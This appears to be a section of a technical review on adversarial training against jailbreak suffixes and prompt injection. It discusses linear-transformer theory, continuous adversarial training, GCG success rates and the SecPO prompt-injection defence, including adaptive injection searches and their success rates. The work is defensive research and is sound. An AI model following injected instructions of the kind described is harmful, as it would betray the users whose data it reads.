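Longer suffixes give an attacker more freedom, but training on them takes more computation. Fu and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on suffixes of one length protects against suffixes of quadratically greater length. Zhang and colleagues credit them with both theoretical and practical evidence for this. Protection therefore depends on the ratio of the square root of the attack's length to the training length, so doubling the training length would protect against attacks four times as long. The result does not fix the constant of proportionality, but if it were 1, training on 20-token suffixes would protect against suffixes of about 400 tokens.

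The theory uses linear transformers, simplified language models whose attention layer omits the softmax. Each prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = w·xᵢ, followed by a new input x_q. The vector w changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples to predict w·x_q. To imitate a suffix, the attacker may shift the inputs of the last M examples by a limited amount. Fu and colleagues proved that training with very few perturbed examples per prompt can make the model strongly robust.

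Fu and Wang extend this setting to CAT. They add an embedding matrix that maps each input to a vector, and training perturbs those vectors by up to ε. The test attack still shifts the original inputs. For a closely related training loss that is easier to solve, they derive the trained model exactly and bound its robust risk by

O( A · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The quantity A grows with the strength and length of the test attack. For a given embedding matrix, a larger training radius lowers the bound. Fu and Wang argue that this explains why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on the input.

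A one-dimensional case shows what the larger radius does. With a long prompt and an embedding that multiplies each input by σ, their solution multiplies the prediction of a model trained without an attack by

s = σ² / (σ² + ε²)

Suppose σ = 1, inputs and task weights are standard normal, and the attacker can shift every example by up to 2. The errors below are half the mean squared error.

| Training radius ε | Factor s | Error without attack | Error under attack |
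|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Very large | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training shrinks every prediction towards zero, which weakens both the attacker's influence and the useful signal. In this case, the most robust model answers zero to every prompt. If the attacker can shift examples by only 1, the error under attack is lowest without adversarial training, at 0.32, and rises to 0.40 with training at ε = 1. The bound still falls as ε grows, because its O(1) term absorbs the error from the lost signal.

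The singular values matter because the same ε does less to larger embeddings. The bound is also much higher when the singular values are uneven. With ε = 1, the fraction in the bound is 1 for singular values of 1 and 1, but 13 for 1.9 and 0.1, although both pairs have the same mean. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT's loss:

β · Σᵢ (σᵢ − mean of σ)²

They tested the result, ER-CAT, on six language models. On Vicuna-7B, the judge preferred ER-CAT's answers to the reference model's 65% of the time, up from 37% with CAT, while GCG's success rate rose slightly, from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-2-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% with little change in usefulness. On Llama-3.1-8B, usefulness fell from 46% to 30% without a consistent gain in robustness. The penalty made training 9% to 36% slower.

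These results do not isolate the penalty's effect. ER-CAT also gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1, while CAT used 0.5, and the lower weight could itself preserve usefulness. Changing β from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on Vicuna-7B or Qwen2.5-7B. CAT with a weight of 0.1 and no penalty would be the right comparison.

### From linear transformers to deployed models

Fu and Wang argue that their setting resembles real models because language models also compute embeddings by matrix multiplication. Experiments by others suggest that linear attention shares some properties with standard attention. Linear transformers are therefore a reasonable place to look for mechanisms, such as the influence of the embeddings' scale.

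However, the setting leaves out the main difficulty with text, because both the training and test attacks move vectors continuously. The theorem therefore does not explain why training inside a small ball would help against a new token far outside it. Predicting a number is also much simpler than deciding whether to refuse a request.

The bound also does not address the robust generalisation gap. In the theorem, training minimises an average over all possible tasks, as if the supply of training prompts were unlimited, and N is the number of examples in one prompt. The theorem therefore cannot show how many harmful requests a safety dataset needs. The evidence that CAT works for deployed models comes from testing them with text attacks.

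### Prompt injection and the case for text attacks

In prompt injection, the user is honest but a web page, email or file that the model reads contains an attacker's instructions. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested continuous attacks for training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist such injections. Their baseline used injections written from fixed templates and taught the model to prefer the answer to the user's request over the answer to the injected one. The continuous versions inserted ten trainable vectors into the injected text and optimised these vectors for five or ten steps before each weight update.

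| Training | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Vectors at random positions, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Vectors at random positions, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Vectors between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Vectors between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| Vectors at the end, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
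| Vectors at the end, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

None of the six continuous versions beat fixed text. With 9,160 test examples, the difference between 2.2% and 1.8% is close to what chance could produce, but the versions that came this near to fixed text lost much of their score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell.

This is evidence against continuous training for prompt injection, but the test favours the baseline because both use fixed templates. The baseline usually fails against attackers who adapt to the model. Two search attacks with up to 800 attempts per example succeeded 89.1% and 84.6% of the time, and an attacker model trained for the purpose succeeded 95.1% of the time with ten attempts. The comparison with continuous training does not include these attacks, so it does not show which version would resist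 them better. Inserting new vectors also differs from CAT, which perturbs the embeddings of the existing text.

Chen and colleagues made much more progress by searching for text attacks during training. One language model proposes injections, another scores how well they work on the current model, and the search tries 240 candidates for each example. Training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. The search also used commercial models. After training, the three adaptive attacks succeeded 29.2%, 31.9% and 23.5% of the time.

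A new loss, SecPO, lowered these rates to 12.3%, 12.2% and 7.0%. The original loss keeps the trained model close to the undefended one on injected inputs, where the undefended model is insecure. SecPO instead uses the undefended model's probabilities on the clean input. With SecPO, average usefulness across six benchmarks was 47.5%, compared with 46.9% for the undefended model.

Chen and colleagues then reused the injections found for Llama to train Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, without a new search. This took 56 GPU-hours. The first search attack succeeded against the resulting model 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% after training on fixed text. Training on the same injections with the original loss lowered the attack's success rate only to 60.9%. ATTA similarly saves computation on images by reusing perturbations from one epoch to the next, but the Llama injections also carried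 over to a different model.
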